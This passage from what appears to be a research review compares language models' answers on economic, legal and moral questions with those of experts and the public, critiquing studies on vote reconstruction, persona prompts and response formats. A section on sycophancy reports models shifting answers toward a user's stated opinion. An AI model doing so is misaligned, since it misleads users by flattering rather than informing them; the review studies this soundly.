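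If s₁ to s₅ are the five similarities, the weight of option k is exp(sₖ/0.01) divided by the sum of the same term over all five options. The model's reconstructed vote is the weighted average of the option numbers, 1 to 5. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If an explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the Agree sample and 0.79 to the Disagree sample, Agree gets 2.7 times the weight of Disagree, although a difference that small could easily come from word choice.

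The researchers compared the models with simulated economists instead of using panelists' votes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write justifications for all 885 questions in the style of three well-known economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. They then converted these texts into votes by the same method.

Ten of the 15 models were closest to the simulated Acemoglu, four to the simulated Saez and only Grok 4.1 to the simulated Cochrane. The average model was almost equally close to all three, at distances of 1.10, 1.12 and 1.16 respectively. The contrast was stronger on the 346 questions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart, with 14 models leaning toward the simulated Acemoglu. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 Chat sided with him on about 55% of these questions and with the simulated Cochrane on about 30%.

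Gürdal and Torul conclude that models reason like saltwater economists but vote like freshwater ones. A simpler explanation is that their method of reconstructing votes from the models' reasoning is often inaccurate. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the reconstructed votes matched the panel's modal vote on 37.6% of questions, compared with 64.6% for its actual votes. On average, the reconstructed votes were between 0.6 and 0.9 steps away from the models' actual votes. Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that models hold stronger opinions than they are willing to vote for. But for all 15 models, the reconstructed votes were also less closely correlated with the experts' average vote than the actual votes were, which is what random error would cause.

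The simulated economists are even weaker evidence for the claim. The researchers report that the simulated Cochrane and Saez often disagreed, which shows that Claude could tell them apart, but not that either would have given the real economist's answers. For instance, Claude may have exaggerated Cochrane's views, and the simulated answers would then be far from nearly every model's.

Simulated experts may also resemble the model playing them more than the people they represent. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models labeled passages of speech while playing different experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 to 0.90 when one model played different experts, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models played the same expert. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models playing distinct security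 professionals often fell back on the same generic best practices. The 15 models in the economics study agree with each other much more than economists do, so if the simulated Acemoglu is just the closest of the three to Claude's default answers, the other models' answers will also tend to be close to his.

The comparison with real panelists is therefore better evidence than the comparison with simulated ones, and it shows at most a slight tilt toward market-oriented economists. Researchers could apply the same method to the comments that many panelists write to explain their votes.

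### A tilt in values and an error about facts

Chupilkin tested how forecast outcomes affect GPT-4o-mini's support for economic policies. He told the model that it was, for example, a finance minister deciding on a stimulus package, gave it forecasts of seven outcomes and asked for a score from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each outcome had a higher and a lower version, which makes 128 combinations. He ran every combination 100 times for each of five kinds of policy, for 64,000 answers in total.

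| Outcome forecast as higher | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | -15.9 |
| Environmental harm | -14.5 |
| Inequality | -14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | -12.7 |
| Public debt | -9.0 |
| Inflation | -7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest effect on every model, ranging from 12 points for the smaller Claude model, Haiku, to 42 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Growth had little effect on any model. He describes the models as left of center. These figures are from the first version of his study, from July 2025, which he revised that December.

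The ranking depends partly on the forecasts he chose. Higher growth meant a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 0.5, while higher environmental harm meant an increase of unstated size in emissions and pollution. A model might give growth more weight if the alternative were a recession. Economists of all schools want low unemployment, so the weight on inequality and the environment is better evidence of a leftward tilt.

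Models could show a clear tilt of this kind and still agree with experts about how the economy works. Two economists can agree on how much a tax would reduce inequality and slow growth but disagree about whether to adopt it. A model that supports the tax sides with one of them without making a factual mistake. In Chupilkin's experiment, the forecasts can't be in dispute because the prompt supplies them. A user with different priorities could still be misled if the model presents its recommendation as what economics implies.

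Lee and colleagues instead tested models on facts, asking them to predict what published economics studies had found. In 878 of the contested findings, the result matched what supporters of either government intervention or free markets would expect. Seventeen of 20 models were more accurate when the result favored intervention. On average, they got 70.3% of those findings right, compared with 59.8% of the findings that favored markets. The gap was 20 points in health care and one point in trade. The other three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, were slightly more accurate on findings that favored markets.

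A model with no political leaning could also produce this apparent ideological error about facts. Of the 878 findings, 57.7% favored intervention. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest in the same proportions as the published results would get about 70% of the findings that favor intervention right and 60% of those that favor markets, almost exactly the average scores. When Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of findings by difficulty, the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, but a model that guesses this way would still show a gap after matching. They acknowledge that the mix of published findings may contribute to the gap. They also note that journals may not publish a representative selection of true effects, in which case a model could match the literature and still be wrong about the economy.

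### What "the expert view" can mean

When disciplines disagree, the majority view depends on how many experts from each discipline the survey includes. In the survey by Drews and colleagues, economists were the only group significantly less keen on direct regulation than the average respondent, while researchers who study transitions to sustainability were keener than average. Sociologists gave low ratings to information campaigns, and psychologists were the most enthusiastic about carbon taxes. Environmental economists made up 21% of the sample. If 70% of them and 40% of everyone else agreed with a statement, 46% of the sample would agree, and a model that endorsed the statement would be in the minority. If environmental economists had been half of the sample, 55% would have agreed, and the same answer would have matched the majority.

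Asking only the relevant discipline helps in some cases. Economists are probably the best judges of whether a carbon tax cuts emissions cheaply, and political scientists are probably the best judges of whether a government could pass one. But how important carbon taxes should be depends on both judgments and on a view about fairness, so no single discipline can settle it.

Experts within a discipline also disagree. Drews and colleagues grouped respondents by their answers to the ten statements on carbon pricing and found that 35% were enthusiasts, 28% undecided and 37% skeptics. More than half of the sociologists were skeptics, while more than half of the environmental economists were enthusiasts. But disciplines differed little on the statements that best separated the three groups, and the researchers concluded that personal differences mattered more than discipline. Experts can also misjudge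 opinion in their own field. Economists and legal scholars expected 78% of their colleagues to consider carbon pricing very or extremely important, but the actual share was lower for both carbon taxes and cap-and-trade.

A chatbot's answer that experts favor carbon pricing would therefore describe about a third of these researchers, as would an answer that experts doubt it. An accurate answer would give the split and show which fields lean which way. Researchers could test models on this by asking them to estimate what share of economists, sociologists and engineers hold each view, and comparing the estimates with the survey.

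## Do models lean toward lay opinion?

There is little evidence that models lean toward lay opinion when they know nothing about the user, but few researchers have tested this directly. A direct test needs answers to the same question from experts, the public and the model, and most studies leave out one of the three. There is stronger evidence that models shift toward opinions a user reveals, which could bring their answers closer to lay opinion in everyday use.

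### Placing a model between experts and the public

With all three answers, a researcher can calculate the model's position between the two groups:

position = (model − public) / (experts − public)

A model's position is 0 if it gives the same answer as the public and 1 if it gives the same answer as the experts. Suppose experts on average put the chance that a policy will work at 80%, the public at 40% and the model at 70%. The model's position is then (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75, three-quarters of the way from the public to the experts.

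All three figures have to measure the same thing. If a survey records only votes, a model that always votes Agree counts as 100%, which would put its position at 1.5 against groups at 80% and 40%. Probabilities and ratings avoid this problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) points out that expert panels and the public interpret phrases such as "very likely" differently, so numbers are safer. Even with good data, a position between the groups can be misleading. A model that answered 50% to everything out of caution would score 0.25 in the example above without leaning toward either group.

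The measure becomes unreliable when experts and the public nearly agree, because it then divides by a number close to zero. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found that 51.4% of economists and 56.3% of the public thought school vouchers would leave most students better off. A model that agreed in 50% of repeated runs would have a position of 1.29, and one that agreed in 60% would have a position of -0.76. Of the 35 economists, 18 agreed. If two more had agreed, the economists' figure would have been above the public's and both signs would have reversed.

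One solution is to plot the model's distance from the public against the experts' distance from the public for many questions, and fit a line through the origin. The slope is the model's average position, with each question weighted by the square of the gap between experts and the public. A question with a 70-point gap counts about 200 times as much as the one on vouchers.

### How far apart are economists and the public?

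Sapienza and Zingales compared the Clark Center's US panel with surveys of about 1,000 American households, conducted between December 2011 and December 2012. Across 19 questions, the percentage who agreed differed between the two groups by 35 points on average.

| Statement, shortened | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 22.5% | 92.5% |
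| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 75.7% | 11.4% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement made US citizens better off on average | 46.2% | 94.6% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 45.6% | 91.7% |
| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 56.3% | 51.4% |

The gap tended to be wider where economists agreed with one another. It was about four points narrower for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of economists who were uncertain or had no opinion, although the evidence for this trend is fairly weak. Politics explained little of the gap. The average gap shrank from 35 points to 30 when Sapienza and Zingales restricted the comparison to Democrats who trusted markets about as much as the economists did.

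Telling people what economists think did little to close the gap between public and expert opinion. Support for the carbon tax statement rose from 23% to 26% when people were first told that nearly all economic experts agreed with it. Every economist on the panel believed that stock prices are hard to predict, but public agreement fell from 55% to 42% when people were told the experts' view.

Sapienza and Zingales think that the two groups were partly answering different questions. Economists may have assumed that the government would return the money from a carbon tax to taxpayers. When the researchers offered people who preferred car standards a carbon tax with a promise to return the money, only 17% changed their minds, and about half of the rest said they didn't trust the government to keep the promise. The public's question also mentioned a tax on gasoline, while the economists' question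 mentioned a tax on the carbon content of fuels. A later comparison, Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, avoided such differences in wording by showing 100 members of the public ten panel statements in the same form as the economists saw them.

A model's rejection of the carbon tax statement might therefore reflect the public's doubts about government rather than an error about the economics. Researchers could use the two stimulus questions to help determine how a model interprets such statements. Economists' agreement was 39 points lower on the second question than on the first, while the public's was only two points lower. If a model accepts the first statement but expresses less confidence in the second, its interpretation matches that of economists.

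### Evidence from economics

The economists' polls provide indirect evidence against a lean toward lay opinion. The models Gürdal and Torul tested matched the panel best where economists were least divided, and the public tends to differ most from economists on those questions. So the models probably agree with economists on many of the questions where the two groups differ most. Researchers could check this by looking up the models' answers to the propositions that Sapienza and Zingales used, though public opinion may have changed since 2012.

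Coupé came closest to a direct test, and his results are less favorable to the models. He found little evidence that ChatGPT-4o would narrow the gap between economists and the public. He also found that it was about equally likely to prefer financial advice from professors and from popular books. Many people probably get their ideas about money from popular books, though these are not the same as public opinion.

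A model's default answers could matter a lot, because conversations seem to change minds more than a line in a survey does. DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026) asked Americans to choose between a common misconception and the economists' view on each of six economic topics. The misconceptions included that trade deficits shrink national wealth and that tax cuts pay for themselves, and 93% of respondents held at least one. After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About a third of the participants who had received no warning about political bias gave up the misconception entirely.

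DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed GPT-4.1 to argue for the economists' view, so their experiment doesn't show which side the model would take on its own. An easy next step would be to give models the same six pairs of statements without that instruction.

### Hidden fees and careless accidents

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) compared eight models with lay people and legal professionals. In the case it used, taken from an earlier survey, a customer is promised that there are no fees, then discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment, disclosed only in the fine print. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people rated both consent and the likelihood of enforcement higher than the professionals did.

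Arbel treated each group's three average ratings as a point in space and measured each model's distance from both points. Five models were closer to the lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the professionals. If each model had been equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more of the eight would have been closer to the lay people 36% of the time.

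But Arbel had told these models to play ordinary Americans. Each run began with a character's name, age, education, income and personality, and an instruction to simulate that person's knowledge and beliefs. So the result does not show that models lean toward lay opinion in ordinary use. When he ran the models without characters, six of the eight were farther from the lay ratings.

The results also differed across the three ratings. The models were close to lay people on enforcement and about midway between lay people and professionals on consent. They rated the fee as less fair than lay people did, which put them nearer the professionals, but the original survey had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on fairness. The professionals' identity is also unclear. Arbel's main text describes them as coming from Harvard and Yale law schools, but a footnote mentions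 92 clerks working in California courts.

His test of negligence is more informative about models without characters. Participants read about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution, and rated that person's negligence on a 21-point scale. The descriptions varied in whether 90% or 10% of people normally take the precaution and whether it was cheap or costly. Legal textbooks emphasize cost, but lay people care more about what others do.

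| Rise in negligence rating | When the precaution is common | When it is cheap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 5.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Models playing characters | 9.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Models without characters | 8.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 |

Arbel stresses that the models share lay people's priorities, since custom affected their ratings more than cost did. But judging by the ratios, cost mattered much more to the models than to lay people, especially without characters, so the models seem to lean more toward the textbooks than toward lay opinion. No lawyers rated these accidents, so we can't place the models between lay people and lawyers.

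Models can also describe lay beliefs without sharing them. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, asked four models to estimate what share of their neighbors people in 125 countries think would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Worldwide, 69% of people would, but people think that only 43% would. When the prompt included the true share for each country, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates of what people believed were off by only about five percentage points on average. A model that reproduces a mistaken belief on request, when the prompt includes the correct figure, hasn't adopted that belief. The models that played Arbel's characters may also have been reproducing beliefs they didn't share.

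### Moral judgments by lay people and philosophers

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) does not show whether models resemble philosophers or lay people, because the two groups did not differ enough. The researchers wrote 12 short stories that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones. Six models, 22 lay people and 12 professional philosophers said which details mattered and why, and reached a verdict. Another 586 people then compared pairs of answers on the quality of their reasoning, such as which one better identified what was morally important. They were not asked whether they agreed with the verdict.

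The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five questions. Three models did worse than the lay people at picking out the important details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and by the study's estimates the judges would have preferred its answer to a lay person's about 41% of the time. In an earlier experiment, which used published stories that set out the moral issues more plainly, every model did at least as well as the lay people.

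The small samples and the way the researchers selected answers may have hidden a difference between philosophers and lay people. For each story, the researchers used only the best answer from each group, chosen from about five or six lay answers but only three by philosophers. The final comparison used answers from nine philosophers. The judges were members of the public, who may value different things in a moral argument than philosophers do.

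### Surveys that could support a better test

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of models, experts and the public on nuclear power or food safety. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews research showing that the public sees more risk in nuclear waste than experts do, so there would be a gap to measure on nuclear power at least.

Recent studies of opinion on the dangers of AI each cover two of the three groups (models, experts and the public). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed AI practitioners and the public about the technology's risks and benefits. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, a question that 1,321 AI researchers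 had answered in a 2023 survey. The median was 10% for the models and 5% for the researchers.

The models' mean, however, was lower than the researchers', at 10.2% compared with 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Whether the models' answers are more or less pessimistic than the experts' therefore depends on which average is used, and adding a sample of the public would not change that. Some models may also have been reporting expert opinion, since 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

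The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economic effects of AI already has answers from economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the public, so a researcher would only have to add models' answers. The comparison works best for policy questions. Among economists, 13.7% supported a government job guarantee and 37.4% supported a universal basic income, compared with 57.1% and 47.9% of the public. A model that supported the job guarantee in 30% of runs would have a position of 0.62, meaning 62% of the way from the public's figure to the economists'.

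The forecasts are much less useful for this purpose. Economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, compared with 59% for the public and 55% for the accurate forecasters. A model that answered 65% would have a position of 3 if we counted economists as the experts and -1.5 if we counted the forecasters. For annual economic growth, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2.5% in every group, so the position can't be calculated.

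It is hard to tell from these questions whether leaning toward the public makes a model less accurate. Forecasts of AI progress and growth can eventually be checked against outcomes, but the groups barely differ on them. The groups differ widely on the job guarantee, but support for it depends partly on values.

### Answers that follow the user

A model that gives experts' answers in a test could still give lay answers to users if it tends to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reviews earlier evidence of this. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models often agree with a user's preferred answer, and that training on human ratings can make this worse. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic on subjective topics, including political questions in which the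 prompt described the user as liberal or conservative.

Some of these tests use questions from expert surveys. The benchmark in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) takes 300 questions each from a survey of philosophers, a survey of language-processing researchers and a political quiz for the public. Each prompt describes a user who states an opinion, and the model then chooses an answer. An answer that matches the user's opinion counts as sycophantic.

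This scoring doesn't distinguish agreement from deference. On a question with two options, a model that ignored the user would match the user's opinion about half the time if users' opinions were evenly split. To get a perfect score, a model would have to contradict every user. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a better design for questions about international conflicts. It compares pairs of answers to prompts that differ only in the user's nationality, and scores each pair +1 if the answer shifts toward the user's country, -1 if it shifts away and 0 if neither.

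The same design would work for economics. Researchers could ask a model about carbon taxes three times: with no information about the user, with a user who agrees with economists, and with a user who doesn't. They would also need to vary the user's background separately, because identity and opinion are different cues, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) recognizes. A model might simplify its answer for a truck driver without changing its conclusion.

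Even a moderate shift could matter on questions where most people disagree with experts. Suppose a model endorses the carbon tax statement 95% of the time when the user agrees with it and 65% of the time when the user doesn't. If users held the public's 2012 views and all revealed their opinion, the model would endorse the statement in 72% of conversations, and its position would be 0.70. Gürdal and Torul's test could not have detected such a shift, because their prompt doesn't describe a user.

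## How much do the results depend on how the model is asked?

In surveys of consumers and the public, changing how researchers ask a question can affect the results as much as changing the model. Nobody seems to have measured this for the economists' polls. Gürdal and Torul used one prompt for every model and question, and acknowledge that they can't say how sensitive their results are to it. The best evidence on most choices about how to ask therefore comes from surveys about products, politics and values.

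### Telling the model that it is an economist

Role instructions seem to make answers sound more expert without making them more accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated the chance that two dice total at least three, then got it wrong when told to answer as a mathematics expert. But roles improved scores on several open-ended tasks that reward structure and tone. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

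*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 questions with and without 38 expert roles. Overall quality barely changed. The language models that judged the answers rated those in expert roles as more knowledgeable and better organized, but less readable and less direct.

A loss of three or four percentage points would be about as large as the margin of error on each model's match rate with the economists. The ranking could still change, because models trained more heavily to follow such instructions lost more accuracy in Hu and colleagues' tests. The role might also help, since predicting economists' most common vote differs from recalling a fact. On climate statements, asking models to answer as a climate scientist made them more overconfident. Researchers could test the role's effect in economics by deleting the sentence that assigns it and rerunning the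 polls.

### Fixed options or free text

The Clark Center's five response options may distort models' answers. *Framing the Narrative* also collected open-ended answers because models, like people, may tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Reversing each proposition would be a simple way to check for this in economics. A model that agrees that a tariff will raise prices should disagree that it will leave them unchanged.

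The largest measured effect of format comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the respondents. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models usually chose 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. On a scale where 1 means that the model's and people's ratings are distributed identically, GPT-4o scored 0.26. The score rose to 0.72 when GPT-4o first wrote a short answer and then converted it to a number, and to 0.88 when the researchers instead compared the text with sample answers.

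A model can produce a realistic spread of answers while judging individual products poorly. When Maier and colleagues removed the respondents' age, income and other characteristics from Gemini's prompt, the similarity score rose to 0.91. But Gemini became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones. Its correlation with the real ratings fell from 92% to 50% of what a repeat survey of real people would achieve.

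Free text has less of an advantage when the aim is to predict each person's answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 million answers to political surveys with ten open models. It scored predictions from 0 to 1, giving each answer option equal weight. On three surveys of how people voted, letting models write freely and then classifying the text scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower than making them choose an option directly. On seven opinion questions with five-point scales, which are closest to the Clark Center's format, free text scored 0.02 higher.

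The order and labeling of the options also affected the answers. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced their text with letters, then measured how consistently each model answered (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). When choosing an option directly, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.74 and those with 7 or 8 billion scored 0.49. Gürdal and Torul's prompt always listed Strongly Agree first.

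### One answer, many samples or a described distribution

Researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly, as Coupé did with ChatGPT, or ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Either method gives them a distribution, rather than a single answer, to compare with a panel's votes.

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on surveys about health, politics and values. They scored each approach on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human distribution, and averaged the scores across five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B. Asking the models to describe the distribution in percentages scored 80.1. Asking the same question five times scored 64.0, and asking five rewordings once each scored 64.1. Adding a demographic role raised the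 score for described percentages by only one point and left the score for repeated answers unchanged. After the researchers adjusted the models' distributions using some of the real survey results, all three approaches scored about 85. Much of the difference between them was therefore a consistent error that a simple correction could remove.

A model's description of how a group's answers are distributed may not match how the model answers as a member of that group. Before a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option's letter, and these probabilities imply a second distribution. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the two distributions on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer as a typical member of each national group. The most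 likely answer differed between the described and implied distributions on 37% of questions. A model could therefore say that A is the most common answer in a country, but choose B when asked to answer as a typical person from that country.

The implied distributions were far too concentrated on one or two options. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out, averaged 0.77 for human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for described distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for implied ones. But the top answers in the two kinds of distribution were about equally close to the most common human answer. If the same holds for economists, asking models for percentages would show more accurately how divided the panel is, but might not raise the match rate.

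Liu and colleagues call the described distribution the model's knowledge and the implied one its behavior. The word "knowledge" overstates what the described distribution shows, because a model with no information about a group can list nearly equal percentages and still score well wherever opinion is divided. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for OLMo's described distributions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options. Any test of described distributions on economists' polls should therefore include a baseline that gives every option 20%.

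Researchers can also average the two distributions as w × implied + (1 − w) × described, where w is the weight on the implied distribution. Across six models and three surveys, Liu and colleagues chose weights that raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from the human distribution also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%.

Gürdal and Torul used a temperature of zero, so they recorded only a model's most likely answer, not how probable each answer was. Grok 4.1 almost never answered Uncertain, but its answers would look the same whether it gave that option a probability of 40% or almost zero.

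### The model's view or most people's

Models usually give the same answer when asked for their own view as when asked what most people think. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, showed 4,407 everyday statements to 35 models and 2,046 people. For each statement, they asked whether the respondent agreed and whether most other people would. The models' two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement did.

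A difference of 10% would affect about 88 of the 885 economic propositions. That's enough to change the order of models with similar match rates, but the changes could cancel out if some turned misses into matches and others did the opposite. The difference may be larger for experts than for the public, because models are less likely to share the views of a small profession. The difference between answering as oneself and as a participant was much larger for religious beliefs than for scientific ones. Researchers could ask models for both their own vote and the panel's most common vote, and score only the second against the panel.

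Nguyen and colleagues also treated a model's probability of answering yes as the share of a simulated population that would agree. The resulting scores for how widely people accept each statement correlated at most 0.43 with the human scores. The human scores had a reliability of only 0.60, so even a perfect simulation could not have reached a correlation close to 1.

### Reasoning before answering

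Letting models reason before answering has no consistent effect on how well they match survey answers. In Ahnert and colleagues' study, writing out reasons before choosing lowered scores by 0.01 to 0.02 on the three voting surveys and raised them by 0.04 on the five-point opinion questions. Kambhatla and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning seemed to help smaller models but not larger ones. The climate tests also showed no steady trend across different thinking budgets.

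The economists' polls allow only a rough comparison of models with and without long reasoning, among DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek V3 Chat, which answered without long reasoning, had a match rate between those of the two that reasoned at length. Gürdal and Torul suggest that long reasoning may make a model less precise in choosing an option, but that doesn't explain why DeepSeek R1 scored higher than V3 Chat. They also note that the other 13 models' results might differ if reasoning were turned on.

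### From a written reason to a vote

Gürdal and Torul tried to avoid the limits of fixed options by scoring the one or two sentences in which each model explained its vote. This is the method behind their comparison with simulated economists, adapted from Maier and colleagues. It compares the model's reason with five reference reasons, one for each option, and turns the similarities into probabilities. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small represents each text as a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities and T is a constant called the temperature, the probability of option k is

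p(k) = exp(sₖ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s₅/T)]

Gürdal and Torul set T to 0.01. This temperature is separate from the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers.

Suppose a reason has a similarity of 0.62 to the Strongly Agree reference, 0.60 to the Agree reference and 0.55 to each of the other three. Dividing by 0.01 gives 62, 60 and 55. Strongly Agree therefore gets exp(2), or 7.4, times the weight of Agree, and their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. The reconstructed vote, which is the average of the option numbers weighted by their probabilities, is 4.87. This is close to the top of the scale, even though the reason was almost as similar to the Agree reference.

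| Scoring of the same reason | Strongly Agree | Agree | Other three together | Reconstructed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.01 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 4.87 |
| T = 0.02 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 4.56 |
| T = 0.05 | 41% | 28% | 31% | 3.80 |
| Maier and colleagues' method | 58% | 42% | 0% | 4.58 |

The last row follows Maier and colleagues, who subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from all five and assigned probabilities in proportion to the remainders. They also averaged the results over six sets of references that they had adjusted by hand to suit their surveys. Gürdal and Torul used one set, written by a model.

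The differences between the raw similarities are so small that they have to be magnified somewhat. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) reports that a text's highest and lowest similarities to the five references typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10. But differences of this size can come from wording. In the paper's pilot test of 17 texts, replacing formal references with everyday language raised the share of correct scores from 53% to 82%.

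The method gave the intended rating 77% of the time on a larger set of 69 texts written by people when it used the embedding software Gürdal and Torul used, and about two-thirds of the time with another program. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o read and rated the texts directly and did better, at 80% to 87%. Many of the texts were opinions about products and services, which often contain emotional language. Short economic arguments may be harder to score, especially since all five references for a question discuss the same subject. Vera Pichardo found that adding the question's text to every reference lowered accuracy from 61% to 54% because it made the references more alike.

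### Do mild votes hide strong views?

The models' written reasons look much more extreme than their votes when scored this way.

| | Votes | Probability from written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| Agree | 59.9% | 24.2% |
| Uncertain | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Disagree | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Strongly Disagree | 2.7% | 13.9% |

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models hold strong views but suppress them when choosing an option, most plausibly because training on human ratings has taught them to appear neutral. If that were the whole explanation, probability would move from Agree to Strongly Agree and from Disagree to Strongly Disagree, and each side's total would stay about the same. Instead, total agreement falls from 60.0% to 46.5%, and total disagreement rises from 27.5% to 34.8%. Scoring errors seem the more likely cause, though some models may have written reasons that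 argued against their own votes. The percentages for all five options are also fairly close to the 20% each would get from random scoring.

The scored reasons matched the modal vote less often, between 28.5% and 38.3% of the time. These lower rates don't refute the claim on their own, because a model whose real view is Strongly Agree will miss a modal vote of Agree. But if the reasons expressed stronger versions of the same opinions, their scores should still rise and fall with the economists' average vote. GPT-5.2's correlation with that average fell from 0.73 for its votes to 0.40 for its reasons. The closest-matching economist also changed for 12 of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2, which was closest to Raj Chetty by its votes and Laura Starks by its reasons.

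Gürdal and Torul report in a footnote, without giving figures, that moderate changes in temperature don't affect their main findings. That check tests only the conversion of similarities into probabilities. Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less extreme but doesn't change which reference is most similar, so a reason matched to the wrong reference will be mismatched at every temperature. Trying different references or different embedding software would be more informative.

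Some of the reasons probably express strong agreement, since models almost never choose Strongly Agree even on propositions that most economists strongly support, but the scores can't show how many. People could rate a sample of the reasons without seeing the votes. Researchers could also score comments by panelists whose votes are known, to see how often the method mistakes Agree for Strongly Agree.

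### Stated confidence and the written reason

For 12 of the 15 models, stated confidence had no significant relationship with how ambiguous the written reason was, which Gürdal and Torul measured by the entropy of the five probabilities. A model whose confidence reflected its reasons should report less confidence when entropy is high. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported slightly less (correlations of -0.08 and -0.07), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported slightly more (0.08).

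With 885 questions, any correlation beyond about 0.07 in either direction would usually be significant, so the measured relationship is close to zero for every model. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models produce their confidence ratings through a mechanism largely separate from their reasoning. If so, a user who sees a carefully qualified explanation followed by "confidence: 8" shouldn't treat the 8 as a summary of the explanation.

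The measure of ambiguity may be the problem instead. It is calculated from the same similarity scores, and a difference of 0.02 between two scores turns an even split into 88% and 12%. If only a tenth of the measure's variation reflected real ambiguity, a true correlation of -0.2 would appear as about -0.06, too small to be statistically significant. Entropy also differs from doubt. A reason that clearly describes the evidence as mixed may closely match the Uncertain reference and get a low entropy, while one that falls between Agree and Strongly Agree gets a higher entropy.

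Claude 3 Haiku gave nearly the same confidence every time, so the test had little variation to explain. The models' written reasons, at one or two sentences, may also be too short to include the doubts that affected a rating. A more direct experiment would add a serious objection to a model's written reason, ask for its confidence again and see whether it falls.

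## How do models compare with expert forecasters once the outcome is known?

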